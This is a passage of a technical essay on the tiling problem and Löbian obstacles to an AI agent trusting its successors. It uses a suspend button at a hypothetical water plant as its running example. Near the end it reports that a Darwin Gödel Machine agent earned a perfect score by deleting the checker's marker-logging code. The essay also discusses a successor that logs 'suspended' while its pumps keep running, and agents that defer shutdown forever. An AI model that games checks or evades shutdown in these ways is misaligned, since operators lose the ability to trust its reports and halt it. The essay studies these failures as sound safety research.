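The agent in this chain keeps its promise to suspend, but the operators cannot count on it doing so soon enough to be useful. A version with faster hardware or a better proof searcher can complete more of the checks, so it may keep the pumps running longer after the button is pressed.

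## The chocolate game: programs that choose their own successors

The chains of theories avoid the Löbian obstacle by giving the agent specially built theories to reason in. An agent could instead keep an ordinary theory and change what it has to prove about a successor. Vladimir Slepnev's *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017) introduces a small game for comparing such requirements.

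A program X is either offered chocolate, or shown the source code of another program Y and asked whether it accepts Y as its successor. X wins if it says yes to chocolate and so does every program it accepts, every program those programs accept, and so on. Otherwise it loses. X can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether PA proves a given sentence, so the time needed to find proofs doesn't matter.

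We can apply Slepnev's game, which is not about shutdown, to the water plant by reading "says yes to chocolate" as "suspends when asked". We say a program complies if it suspends itself within k steps of every press. A program wins if it and every program on every chain of accepted successors comply. This version leaves out the fallback action and any press during an installation, but it keeps the hard part, which is trusting a successor to choose its own successors.

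### Copies and provable winners

The simplest winning program complies and accepts nobody. It is safe, but the plant never gets better planning code.

Another winning program complies and accepts only exact copies of itself, so it rejects even a version with a renamed variable. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) addresses the same difficulty in a game where two programs read each other's code and then choose whether to cooperate. Each program does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that could also cooperate with different code.

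A third program accepts Y if PA proves that Y wins. If PA is sound, this program wins, and it accepts any fixed controller that PA can prove compliant. But it rejects itself because of the Löbian obstacle. If PA were inconsistent, the program would accept every program and lose, so a proof that it wins would also prove Con(PA).

### A rule that accepts everything

Löb's theorem helps in the cooperation game. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) explains that a program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Suppose two such programs meet. If PA proves that both cooperate, then each has the proof it needs, so both cooperate. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves that both cooperate.

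Slepnev tried to use the same effect for successors. In this version, X complies and accepts Y if PA proves "if X wins, then Y wins". X accepts itself, because "if X wins, then X wins" is trivial, and it accepts every provable winner. Unfortunately, it also accepts every loser. Write W(X) for "X wins" and A for "X accepts Y", where Y can be any program at all. PA proves each of these lines:

1. A → (W(X) → W(Y)), because a winner accepts only winners.
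2. □A → □(W(X) → W(Y)), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □(W(X) → W(Y)) → A, because this is X's rule for accepting Y.
4. □A → A, from lines 2 and 3.
5. A, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Lines 1 and 5 together prove W(X) → W(Y), so X does accept Y. If Y ignores the button, X loses by accepting Y, and "if X wins, then Y wins" is true only because X doesn't win. At the water plant, an agent can pass the sensible-sounding test "my successor is safe if I am" by making itself unsafe.

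### Counting the steps to a loss

Slepnev's working rule measures how far away a loss is. A program loses in one step if it fails to comply, in two steps if it accepts a program that fails to comply, and so on. It can't lose in n steps if every program on every chain of up to n programs, starting with itself, complies. X complies, and it accepts Y if PA proves this statement:

for every n, if X can't lose in n steps, then Y can't lose in n steps.

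If PA is sound, X wins. The proof is by induction on the number of steps, n. X can't lose in one step because it complies. Suppose it can't lose in n steps. For any Y that X accepts, PA proves that Y can't lose in n steps either, and this is true because PA is sound. So X can't lose in n+1 steps.

X accepts itself, since the statement is trivial when Y is X. The argument that ruined the previous rule now fails at line 1. If X accepts Y and can't lose in n steps, then Y is only guaranteed not to lose in n−1 steps, but the rule requires n. The count drops by one with each generation, much like the countdown in parametric polymorphism, although Slepnev was not sure whether the two ideas are related.

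The rule also accepts modified versions of X. Suppose X′ has better planning code, complies, and applies the same rule with its own name in place of X's. Let E be the statement that, for every n, X can't lose in n steps exactly when X′ can't. If PA proves E, then X and X′ accept exactly the same successors, and since both comply, E is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves E. The two versions therefore accept each other, which is what the water-plant agent needs for its upgrade.

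One reader took "steps" to mean steps of computation and described a program that runs X to the end and then refuses the chocolate. Because it acts only after X has finished, it can't lose in fewer computation steps than X takes, but it certainly loses. Slepnev replied that the steps are links in the chain of successors. At the plant, the time limit k therefore belongs in the definition of complying, and n counts only generations.

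X can accept itself without proving that it wins. It still can't prove that it wins, because such a proof would again establish Con(PA). X's designers can prove it, but only if they assume that PA is sound.

Wei Dai suggested another rule to Slepnev by email. X complies, and it accepts Y if PA proves that Y complies and that Y accepts only programs that X would accept. X would then have directly accepted any program further down the chain, so again X wins if PA is sound. X also accepts itself.

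Slepnev found a program that his own rule accepts and Dai's rejects, but left it as a puzzle for readers. We can build one with the oracle. Let Z comply, but let it accept a program that ignores the button if PA proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Let Y comply, and let it use the oracle to check whether PA proves this, accepting Z only if PA does not. Y accepts Z only when Z does no harm, so PA can prove that Y wins, and Slepnev's rule accepts Y. Under Dai's rule, X rejects Z because PA cannot rule out that Z does harm. Assuming that ZFC is consistent and PA is sound, Y accepts Z, so PA can't prove that Y accepts only what X would, and Dai's rule rejects Y.

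### Payor's rule

James Payor, in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), changes the property that the agent has to prove. In terms of the suspend button, the new property is:

good(X) ↔ X complies, and for every Y that X accepts, □good(Y).

Here □ means provability in the agent's theory T. The definition refers to itself, but "good" appears on the right-hand side only inside □, as part of a quoted sentence, so the diagonal lemma guarantees that a formula satisfying it exists.

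Payor's agent complies, and it accepts Y exactly when □good(Y). If X is this agent, we can replace "X accepts Y" in the definition with □good(Y):

good(X) ↔ X complies, and for every Y, □good(Y) → □good(Y).

The right-hand side is trivially true, so T proves good(X), and X accepts itself.

In the six-line argument, the old version had to infer "this action is safe" from "the new version has proved that this action is safe". Payor's agent only has to show that its successor will have a proof, which it can do by reading the successor's code. Payor thinks the usual agent fails because it looks now for a single proof that all future proofs are trustworthy, and that it should instead prove that whenever a new successor appears, there will be a proof that the successor is safe. Payor credits the idea to Giles, who had suggested it 13 years earlier.

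The requirement that X complies is essential. Suppose we defined a property ψ so that ψ(Y) holds if Y is safe or if □ψ(Y). Then for every Y, including programs that ignore the button, T would prove □ψ(Y) → ψ(Y) and therefore, by Löb's theorem, ψ(Y). Under Payor's definition, a program that ignores the button is not good, whatever T can prove about it.

A few examples help to show which successors the rule accepts:

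- It accepts provable winners if all the programs involved accept successors only by finding proofs. Suppose T proves that Y wins. Then T proves that Y complies, and whenever Y accepts some Z, T can check the acceptance and so prove that Z wins too. Payor uses Löb's theorem to extend this argument down the whole chain. It fails for the Y in the ZFC example, which accepts Z because a proof does *not* exist.
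- It accepts the program that accepts only provable winners, under the same condition. That program rejects both itself and Payor's agent.
- It rejects a program that accepts Y when □□good(Y), that is, when it finds a proof that a proof exists. To accept this program, T would have to prove □□good(Y) → □good(Y) for every Y. If Y ignores the button, this amounts to □□(0 = 1) → □(0 = 1), and by Löb's theorem T would then prove its own inconsistency.

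The last program is safe if T is sound, because a proof that a proof exists then means that one does exist. Such a successor could be useful at the water plant, where it might prove a theorem that every pump controller of a certain type has a safety proof, and then install such controllers without constructing each proof. The old version can approve a successor with one such shortcut built in if it has already proved the theorem, but it can't give a successor general permission to use whatever shortcuts the successor discovers later.

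Payor's agent also can't approve a successor that uses the same rule with a stronger theory, such as T + Con(T). The agent would have to prove that whenever the stronger theory proves good(Y), so does T. If Y ignores the button, this implies that T + Con(T) is consistent if T is. T + Con(T) could then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out unless T + Con(T) is inconsistent.

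### Is this just copying?

Payor asked whether the change was only a disguised form of quining, the technique by which a program refers to its own source code. One argument against this is that the agent accepts programs that use a different rule, such as accepting only provable winners.

A commenter thought the problem lay in the definition of "good". Self-referential equations like this one usually have infinitely many solutions, so different agents could use different versions of the property. As in proposals based on quining, an agent would then trust a copy of itself but usually not a variant that had chosen another solution. Payor replied that the self-reference was legitimate because it occurs only inside the quotation.

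The commenter then withdrew the objection, because Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent. Suppose good₁ and good₂ both satisfy the definition. If T proves that they agree about every program, then □good₁(Y) and □good₂(Y) are equivalent for every Y. Since "good" appears on the right-hand side of the definition only in this form, it follows that good₁ and good₂ agree about every program. T can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that they agree. Two agents that chose different solutions will therefore accept each other, provided they use the same theory.

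The agent does more than copy itself, but Payor still calls the method brittle. It works because there is room to insert an extra □ just before the successor starts its own proof search. Payor thinks the same change would fit the standard versions of the tiling problem, but would prefer a theory of self-trust that produced it without careful design by hand.

### What the operators have to assume

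T proves that Payor's agent is good, but this doesn't mean T proves that every descendant complies. A good agent complies and accepts only successors that T proves to be good. Concluding that those successors really are good requires trusting T's proofs. The agent can't trust its own theory's proofs in this way, so the operators have to.

For a suspend deadline, Payor's agent and Slepnev's step-counting rule need more than the consistency of T. Let T be PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. T is consistent, but it proves its own inconsistency and therefore proves □good(Z) for every Z. It follows in T that any program that complies is good. Payor's agent, using T, would accept a successor that obeys the button but accepts any program as its own successor, and that successor could then install a program that ignores the button. Slepnev's rule would fail in the same way if its agent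 used T in place of PA.

T's 1-consistency is enough if every program on the chain accepts successors by finding proofs. Suppose X accepts Y, and Y accepts Z. T proves that Y complies, which is a Π1 statement, so it is true. T also proves that Y accepted Z, and therefore proves □good(Z). This is a Σ1 statement, "there is a number that codes a proof of good(Z)", so it is true because T is 1-consistent. T therefore proves good(Z), and the same reasoning applies to whatever Z accepts.

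Fallenstein's chain of theories needed only consistency to pass on a deadline. Payor's agent keeps the same theory forever, but its operators have to assume 1-consistency. That assumption is easy to accept in practice, since anyone who believes that the axioms of PA are true already believes that PA is 1-consistent.

A more serious drawback is that the agent never learns that its descendants will suspend on time. This doesn't matter if it only has to decide whether to install them. But suppose it must prove that everything it has built will stop on command before it may start a risky pumping operation. A proof that its successors are good won't be enough, because deriving S_k from that proof requires the step that Löb's theorem blocks.

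### Payor's lemma

Slepnev's game grew out of work on cooperation. *Self-modification as a game theory problem* (Slepnev, 2017) argued that a good theory of cooperation between AIs would also be a theory of stable self-modification, because both require an agent to judge a program as complex as itself. Commenters pointed out that a stranger can show an agent fake source code, whereas an agent that builds its own successor knows the successor's code. This makes the successor problem easier in one respect, but it doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle.

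Payor had earlier found a result about cooperation that does some of the work of Löb's theorem with fewer assumptions. Andrew Critch, in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Loeb's Theorem* (2023), published it as Payor's lemma:

If T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x.

The proof takes six lines:

1. x → (□x → x), which is true by logic alone.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
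4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by D1.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Löb's theorem would give x directly from line 4, so the lemma proves nothing new for provability in PA. But the lemma's proof doesn't use the self-referential sentence L or D3, the condition that T proves □A → □□A.

Critch used the lemma to show that a group of programs can cooperate. Let x be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates". Each program cooperates if it can prove that a proof of x available to the whole group would make x true. Together, these rules satisfy the lemma's assumption, so everyone cooperates. By Critch's count, this argument takes about six lines of logic, while one that first proves Löb's theorem takes about 18.

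Payor was at first unsure how different such arguments are from ordinary uses of Löb's theorem. In a note added to *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Loeb* (Payor, 2023), Payor concludes that they seem to have a better foundation, but has no good explanation for why.

Abram Demski hopes that the lemma can replace Löb's theorem when agents reason with probabilities. *Comparing Payor and Loeb* (Demski, 2025) reads □x as belief in x and □(□x → x) as trust in that belief. Löb's theorem then makes trust equivalent to belief, which is clearly wrong for probabilities. Someone can trust their estimate of the chance of rain and still think rain unlikely. Cooperation based on Löb's theorem is also fragile, because it can depend on whether an agent reasons in PA or in PA + Con(PA), even if the agent is almost certain that both are sound.

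*Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (Demski, 2023) shows where the two proofs differ. Let B(x) mean that x has a probability above some fixed threshold, such as 0.9. Löb's proof relies on D2, which would now have to let us infer B(b) from B(a → b) and B(a). But if a → b and a each have a probability just above 0.9, we can conclude only that the probability of b is above 0.8, so each use of D2 can weaken the belief.

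Payor's proof uses D2 only at line 2, for an implication that T has already proved. If T proves a → b, then b is at least as probable as a, so B(a) implies B(b). The proof also needs D1, which holds if everything T proves has probability 1. So on these assumptions, if T proves B(B(x) → x) → x, then T proves x.

Demski considered this result unfinished. The two assumptions are consistent, because an agent could satisfy them by giving every statement a probability of 1, but such an agent would be useless. Demski had not shown that they remain consistent for an agent that can reason about its own probabilities once the other usual laws of probability are added. As of the 2025 comparison, Demski also had not found a way to turn the lemma into a general method for making decisions under uncertainty.

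## High probability in place of proof

The agent at the water plant could have its verifier accept a new version whenever S_k has a probability of at least 99.9 percent, instead of requiring proof. Line 4 of the six-line argument required that whatever the new version proves about C is true. It would now require the old version to give C(a) a conditional probability of at least 0.999, given that the new version assigns it at least 0.999. This looks easier to justify, because an agent that accepts a small chance of error doesn't have to rule out every inconsistency in its theory. But if both versions estimate probabilities by the same method, the old version still has to reason about its own reasoning.

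### A system that describes its own probabilities

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked out a system of logic that can state its own probabilities. They were responding to Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences, because it would then contain a liar sentence, "this sentence is false". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem, since a language can contain its own "subjective probability" function even though it cannot contain its own truth predicate.

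The construction, as *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains it, starts with a function P that assigns a probability to every sentence. P must be coherent, which means that it behaves as if each model of the theory had a weight, with P(φ) as the total weight of the models in which φ is true. The language also contains a symbol for P, which applies to quoted sentences such as 'φ'. The reflection principle connects the function to the symbol. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

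if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

If the system gives S_k a probability of 0.9995, for example, then it is certain that this probability lies between 0.9994 and 0.9996.

To see how this avoids the liar's contradiction, let G be the sentence "P('G') is less than 0.3". If P(G) were below 0.3, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, and so to G, which contradicts P(G) being below 0.3. If P(G) were above 0.3, the system would assign probability 1 to G being false, so P(G) would be 0, which is also a contradiction. P(G) must therefore be exactly 0.3. If the system also had to assign probability 1 to that exact value, it would be certain that G is false, and the contradiction would return. But the principle only requires certainty about open intervals that contain P(G), and every open interval containing 0.3 includes values on both sides of it. The system can therefore be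 certain that P(G) is within a billionth of 0.3 without being certain whether it is below. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the 2013 announcement of the result, describes the system as assigning about 30 percent probability to P(G) being slightly below 0.3 and 70 percent to its being slightly above. Christiano thought this a modest limitation, since programmers don't rely on exact comparisons of decimal numbers either.

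The proof that such a P exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology. Each coherent function Q has a list of all the true statements of the form "Q('φ') lies between a and b", written with the symbol P in place of Q. Q is then matched with the collection of coherent functions that are certain of everything on its list. The theorem shows that some function belongs to its own collection, and this function satisfies the reflection principle. The proof also depends on using open intervals instead of exact values. If a series of functions approaches a limit whose value for φ lies strictly between a and b, the values in the series must eventually lie there too, but they may never equal the limit's value exactly.

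The proof does not show how to compute P. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* later showed that some function of this kind is limit-computable, meaning a program can produce estimates that converge on the right values. However, the program's output doesn't indicate how close the current estimates are, so a verifier could not simply use them to determine whether S_k has passed 99.9 percent.

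### Where Löb's proof breaks down

Löb's theorem has a natural counterpart for probabilities. Let T be a theory that can reason about P, and write B_a(φ) for "φ has probability at least 1 − a". The counterpart would be, for any a below 1:

If T proves B_a(φ) → φ, then T proves φ.

Löb's proof relied on three conditions. Since the system knows its own probabilities only approximately, reasonable versions of them need small allowances for error:

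- D1: if T proves A, then T proves B_a(A) for every a > 0.
- D2: T proves B_a(A → B) → (B_b(A) → B_{a+b}(B)).
- D3: T proves B_a(A) → B_c(B_{a+b}(A)) for all b, c > 0.

In D2 the errors add up, as they did in Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*. In D3, if a sentence has a probability of exactly 95 percent, the system is nearly certain that the probability is at least 94.9 percent, but not that it is at least 95 percent.

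Now let L be the sentence "if L is at least 95 percent probable, then φ", and suppose we follow the earlier proof. The errors from D2 don't affect the argument, because the assumption about φ leaves room for them. The allowance in D3 blocks the proof, because it applies to L itself. Line 8 becomes something like "if L is at least 95.1 percent probable, then φ", but to get L at line 9, we would need the same conclusion from 95 percent. We can make this gap as small as we like but can't close it.

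No other proof can succeed, because the counterpart is false, as the case where φ is 0 = 1 shows. T disproves 0 = 1, so by D1 it also proves that the negation is, say, at least 99 percent probable. If T proves that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it also proves that 0 = 1 is at most 1 percent probable. T then proves "If 0 = 1 is at least 95 percent probable, then 0 = 1", because it refutes the first half, but it does not prove 0 = 1. The same example works for every a below 1. It also shows that no coherent system that proves these probabilities add up to 1 can satisfy D3 without the allowance.

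A weak version of Löb's theorem might survive, in which T proves φ if it proves that any probability above zero for φ would make φ true. This would be harmless. The system can't distinguish a probability of zero from a very small positive one, so almost every sentence counts as having a positive probability. If a theory can derive φ from such a weak condition, it would be no surprise if it could also prove φ outright.

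So Löb's theorem no longer rules out self-trust, but the agent also needs a reason to accept its successor's judgement. According to the announcement, the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone gave a computable version of the theory and showed a self-modifying agent using it.

### Every version is confident and none suspends

Fallenstein showed in 2014 that the system falls into the procrastination paradox, in which each agent leaves a task to the next. According to Fallenstein and Soares, it does so "in almost the same form" as systems based on proof.

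Suppose someone has pressed the suspend button at the water plant, and the agent has promised only to suspend the plant eventually. Let E(n) be the statement "some version after version n suspends the plant". Version n suspends the plant unless P('E(n)') is at least 0.99.

1. E(n+1) implies E(n), so P(E(n+1)) is no greater than P(E(n)).
2. Suppose P(E(n)) is below 0.99. Then so is P(E(n+1)), and by the reflection principle the system is certain of this.
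3. It is therefore certain that version n+1 will suspend the plant, so P(E(n)) is 1, which contradicts line 2.
4. So P(E(n)) is at least 0.99 for every n, and no version ever suspends the plant.

All the versions are at least 99 percent confident of something false. A deadline prevents this, as it did for proofs, because at the last permitted step the probability that a later version will suspend in time is 0.

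Reflective oracles, which grew out of Christiano's logic, have the same weakness. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that reports whether a randomised program outputs 1 with a probability above a given number, even if the program consults the same oracle. It may answer at random when the probability equals that number. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes a sequence of agents who can each press a button. Let B_i be the probability that agent i or a later agent presses it. Agent i must press the button if B_{i+1} is below 1, and may otherwise do anything. If B_i were below 1, then B_{i+1} would be too, so agent i would have to press the button, making B_i equal to 1. Every B_i is therefore 1. But nothing makes any particular agent press, so the oracle can predict without contradiction that the button will be pressed, even though no agent presses it.

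The 2013 system also can't be certain that it is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle. If it were, it could reason that if P('G') were below 0.3, it would be certain of this and hence of G, so P('G') would be 1, which isn't below 0.3. It would conclude that G is false and assign it a probability of 0, but the only possible value is 0.3. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that the system can't even assign a positive probability to being coherent and satisfying a version of the reflection principle stated inside the system. An old version that satisfies this principle therefore can't assign even a one percent probability to a successor with the same P satisfying it too.

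### Self-trust in the limit

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced a computable alternative, logical induction, in 2016. According to the LessWrong page *Löb's theorem*, the Löbian obstacle was a major focus of MIRI's work from about 2011 to 2016 but became much less important after logical induction was invented.

A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them day by day. We can think of the probabilities as prices. At a price of 0.70, a trader can pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the sentence is true. By definition, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from the prices while risking only a limited amount. If the prices kept failing to reflect a pattern that an efficient program can detect, a trader could exploit this repeatedly, so the inductor has to learn such patterns, often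 long before it has proofs.

The inductor's self-trust property concerns its own later prices. Roughly, conditional on its price for φ being above p on some later day, today's inductor gives φ a probability of at least p. This is the kind of statement the old version needs in place of line 4. A sharp threshold would fail for G, since G is false whenever its probability is at least 0.3, so Garrabrant and colleagues use a gradual one. Let w be 0 if the later price is p or less and 1 if it is p + δ or more, rising linearly in between. Let v be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Then today's expected value of w × v is at least p times today's expected value of w, apart from an error that shrinks to zero over time.

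The error disappears only in the limit because the requirement rules out only unlimited profits. If the inductor distrusted its future self by a fixed margin on infinitely many days, a trader could make an unlimited profit. But a trader who exploits a thousand days of bad prices makes only a finite profit. We could replace the first million days of prices with arbitrary numbers, and the result would still be a logical inductor. An agent deciding today whether to install the new version therefore can't use this property to judge whether its current trust is justified.

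The later inductor is also the same program after more computation, not a redesigned successor. A restricted tiling theorem covers an agent that uses a logical inductor to choose between two actions at each step. Suppose it considers handing over its choices to some other efficient program for c steps. In the limit, it expects to gain nothing by the switch, measured relative to what is still at stake. The proof and its assumptions reveal several obstacles to a more general result:

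- The other program has to be blind. Its actions can't depend on what it observes or on the inductor's future prices, because the agent has to work out each one in advance, which conflicts with the Vingean principle.
- The number c is fixed. The proof extends trust one step at a time and needs 2^c approximate equalities to hold together. If c grew over time, new equalities might arrive faster than the inductor could learn the old ones. It is like swimming to an island that keeps receding: the swimmer may be sure that steady swimming would get there but doubt, at each stroke, whether the next will follow.
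- The agent has to judge actions well even after a recent past in which it behaved unusually. It gets little feedback about things it never does, and it has probably never tried most rewrites of its own code.
- If the future agent will have forgotten something that the present one knows, predicting the future agent's opinion no longer settles what the present one should think.
- An environment can simulate the agent and penalize whatever it predictably does, which gives the agent a reason to become something else.

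The lack of feedback is especially awkward for a suspend button, which the operators may press only once in several years.

### Adding up the risk

An error that shrinks to zero can still be too large. The table compares three patterns for the probability that the button fails at generation n, given that it still works at generation n−1. The chances in the first two rows assume that the button survives each generation independently.

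| Risk at generation n | Chance that the button works after 1,000 generations | After 1,000,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 every time | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1/(n+1) | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.01/(n(n+1)) | at least 99% | at least 99% |

In the second row, the risk keeps falling, but the chance of surviving N generations is only 1/(N+1), which approaches zero because the risks have no finite sum. In the third row, the risks add up to no more than 1 percent, however many generations follow. The probability of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the individual probabilities, so it also stays within 1 percent, even if the failures aren't independent. A self-trust error that shrinks toward zero at an unknown rate could belong to either row.

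The third schedule allows a risk of 0.5 percent at the first generation but only about one in 100 million at the thousandth. To be 95 percent confident that the button meets that last limit, the operators would have to press it on test copies about 300 million times without a failure, and assume that real presses resemble the test presses.

Such tests are possible only because S_k has a deadline, so that each press gives a result after k steps.

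### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Recent self-improving systems rely on tests. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several inspired by Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, including the Gödel Agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring the productivity of a whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants.

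In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider it impossible in practice to prove a benefit for most changes to an AI system. Their system starts with one coding agent, a Python program built around a language model that stays fixed. At each iteration, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent studies the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The modified agent then takes the coding tests. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks it attempted on the benchmark SWE-bench, up from 20 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

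The Darwin Gödel Machine adds a new agent to its archive if the agent compiles and can still edit a codebase, even if it performs worse than its parent. The system checks this on a first set of ten tasks, so every generation has to keep the ability to modify code. A suspend test could work the same way, but neither of the main runs tested a safety property. The safety measures were outside the agents: isolated environments, time limits, people who monitored the changes, and a record of each agent's ancestry. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour, but they warn that the loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations if a benchmark leaves out a property such as safety.

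In another run, Zhang and colleagues tested something closer to safety by scoring agents on how well they stopped the language model from writing out the results of tools it had never used, as it sometimes did. The checker inserted special markers when an agent really used a tool, then searched the model's text for imitations. Over 150 iterations, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by improving how it detected and removed invented tool use. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications by deleting the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The checker then found no imitations, but the model continued to invent results. This happened even though the checking functions were hidden from the agents, and Zhang and colleagues saw such behaviour more often when the functions were visible.

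A suspend test that relies on a successor's own log would have the same weakness. The successor could pass by recording "suspended" while its pumps kept running. The operators would have to measure the pumps and processors directly, and even then, the test wouldn't cover whatever the successor goes on to build.

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change how it maintains the archive or selects parents. *Hyperagents* (2026) also lets agents modify the procedure that proposes and applies modifications. As agents become able to edit more of the system, it matters more which tests they can't edit.

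### A budget for false approvals

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the acceptance rule a total error budget. Before each test, the system freezes the candidate and the current version and reserves a share of the budget. It then compares the two on fresh examples and installs the candidate only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough. With a total budget of 5 percent, the share for attempt k could be 0.05/(k(k+1)), the same pattern as the third row of the table. If each test is valid, the probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5 percent.

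One of their tests uses a martingale, the tool Steinhardt recommended to Fallenstein in 2013. The system starts with a stake of 1 and bets a fraction λ of it on the candidate in each comparison. It then multiplies the stake by 1 + λX, where X is the candidate's score minus the current version's and lies between −1 and 1. The system accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the share reserved for the attempt. When the candidate is no better on average than the current version, the stake isn't expected to grow, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

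Keeping a test's chance of error within a small share of the budget takes fairly few comparisons. Suppose a candidate is really better by 10 percentage points and we want a 90 percent chance of accepting it. By a formula that Wu and colleagues give for a simpler test, about 2,400 comparisons are enough at the first attempt and 6,300 at the thousandth, where the share is one in 20 million. These numbers are far smaller than the 300 million button presses above because it is much easier to make a test less likely to err about an average than to show that a successor almost never fails.

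Wu and colleagues tried the rule on a program that chooses settings for numerical integration, in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds. With only a quick screening test, 76.5 percent of the runs accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. With the error budget, none did, but the runs needed about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5 percent test at each step also made no errors and needed fewer comparisons than the budget. In simulations with random effects, the budget reduced the share of runs with a false approval from 3–4 percent to 0.2 percent or less. Nearly all the false approvals it prevented were of changes that made no difference, and it also rejected more of the useful changes. Wu and colleagues also used the rule in training an image classifier. The rule accepted one update, which raised accuracy on held-out images from 65.4 to 77.4 percent, and rejected the next. All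 these experiments measured accuracy or usefulness rather than a safety property.

Under this rule, the agent will almost surely stop approving rewrites at some point, as it did with the finite stack of theories, if there is a fixed limit on how strongly any one test can favour a candidate. With such a limit, the probability of accepting even an excellent candidate shrinks in proportion to that candidate's share of the budget, so the expected number of acceptances over all time is finite. Stronger evidence in later tests can avoid this. Starting a new budget is not a solution, because the original guarantee would no longer hold.

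The rule also wouldn't work for S_k without changes. Suppose a version scores 1 if it suspends by the deadline and 0 otherwise. If the current version always suspends in time, no candidate can do strictly better, so every acceptance would count as an error. The operators could accept candidates that are only slightly worse than the current version, but the losses could accumulate. With a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, a hundred generations could lose 10 points. Wu and colleagues cite research by Jean Feng and others on medical prediction software, which studied this kind of decline under the name "bio-creep". Comparing every candidate with a fixed standard would prevent the decline, but the guarantee would still concern only average scores. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't limit catastrophic losses in unusual cases.

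The guarantee also depends on a protected layer that no candidate can rewrite, which contains the evaluator, the test data and the budget record. This is close to Weaver's proposal to put parts of the code off limits, and it avoids the Löbian obstacle in the same way. Replacing the protected layer would require a separate argument that the new one is valid, which a certificate issued under the old rules can't provide.

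## Tiling a whole decision procedure: the 2025 theorems

Operators would have less need for a protected layer if the agent did not want to rewrite it. *Understanding Trust*, the 2025 paper in which Demski and colleagues applied the word "tiling" to properties, examines when an agent would not want to. The agent in this paper takes whichever action has the highest expected utility, rather than looking for proofs that its actions are safe, so the question is whether rewriting itself could ever have higher expected utility than leaving itself alone.

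### Trust between agent-moments

An agent-moment is an agent at the instant of a single decision, so the agent that runs the water plant for a year is a long series of agent-moments. One agent-moment, the trustor, trusts another, the trustee, if it doesn't prefer to modify the trustee when it can. A set of properties tiles if earlier agent-moments trust later ones even when the earlier ones could make changes that destroy those properties.

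Trust in this sense depends on which changes the agent can make to itself. An agent that can change only the colours of its control panel will trivially trust its later self. A test of whether the agent would keep its suspend button has to let it delete the suspend code.

### Updateless decision theory

The theorems concern updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Under most decision theories, an agent revises its probabilities after each observation and then chooses the best action. An updateless agent keeps its original probabilities, called its prior, and takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance for the situation it is in.

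The two approaches give different answers in counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, provided the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. An agent that has seen heads and updated on it refuses, because paying would now only lose it $10. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45, while refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent already pays, but an updating agent that knew the toss was coming would want to rewrite itself into one that pays, so its way of deciding doesn't tile.

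Dai proposed two versions. A policy π is a table that gives an action for every possible observation, and E is expected utility according to the prior.

- UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy π with the highest E(u | my policy is π).
- UDT 1.0 waits for an observation o, then chooses the action a with the highest E(u | I take a when I observe o).

UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button on each of two tries. Its memory of the first try is erased before the second, but it always knows which try it is on. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it assigns probability q to pressing red on the other try, pressing red is worth an expected 5q dollars and pressing green 10(1 − q). It therefore presses red whenever q is above two thirds, so it can press red both times and get only $5. UDT 1.1 compares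 complete policies instead, so it chooses green both times.

### Theorem 1: one big decision

Some actions, called self-modifying, force particular entries in the agent's policy. At the water plant, such an action tonight could change the entry for "button pressed" from "suspend" to "keep pumping". Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the policy unchanged, as when a robot only pretends to use a soldering iron on its own circuits.

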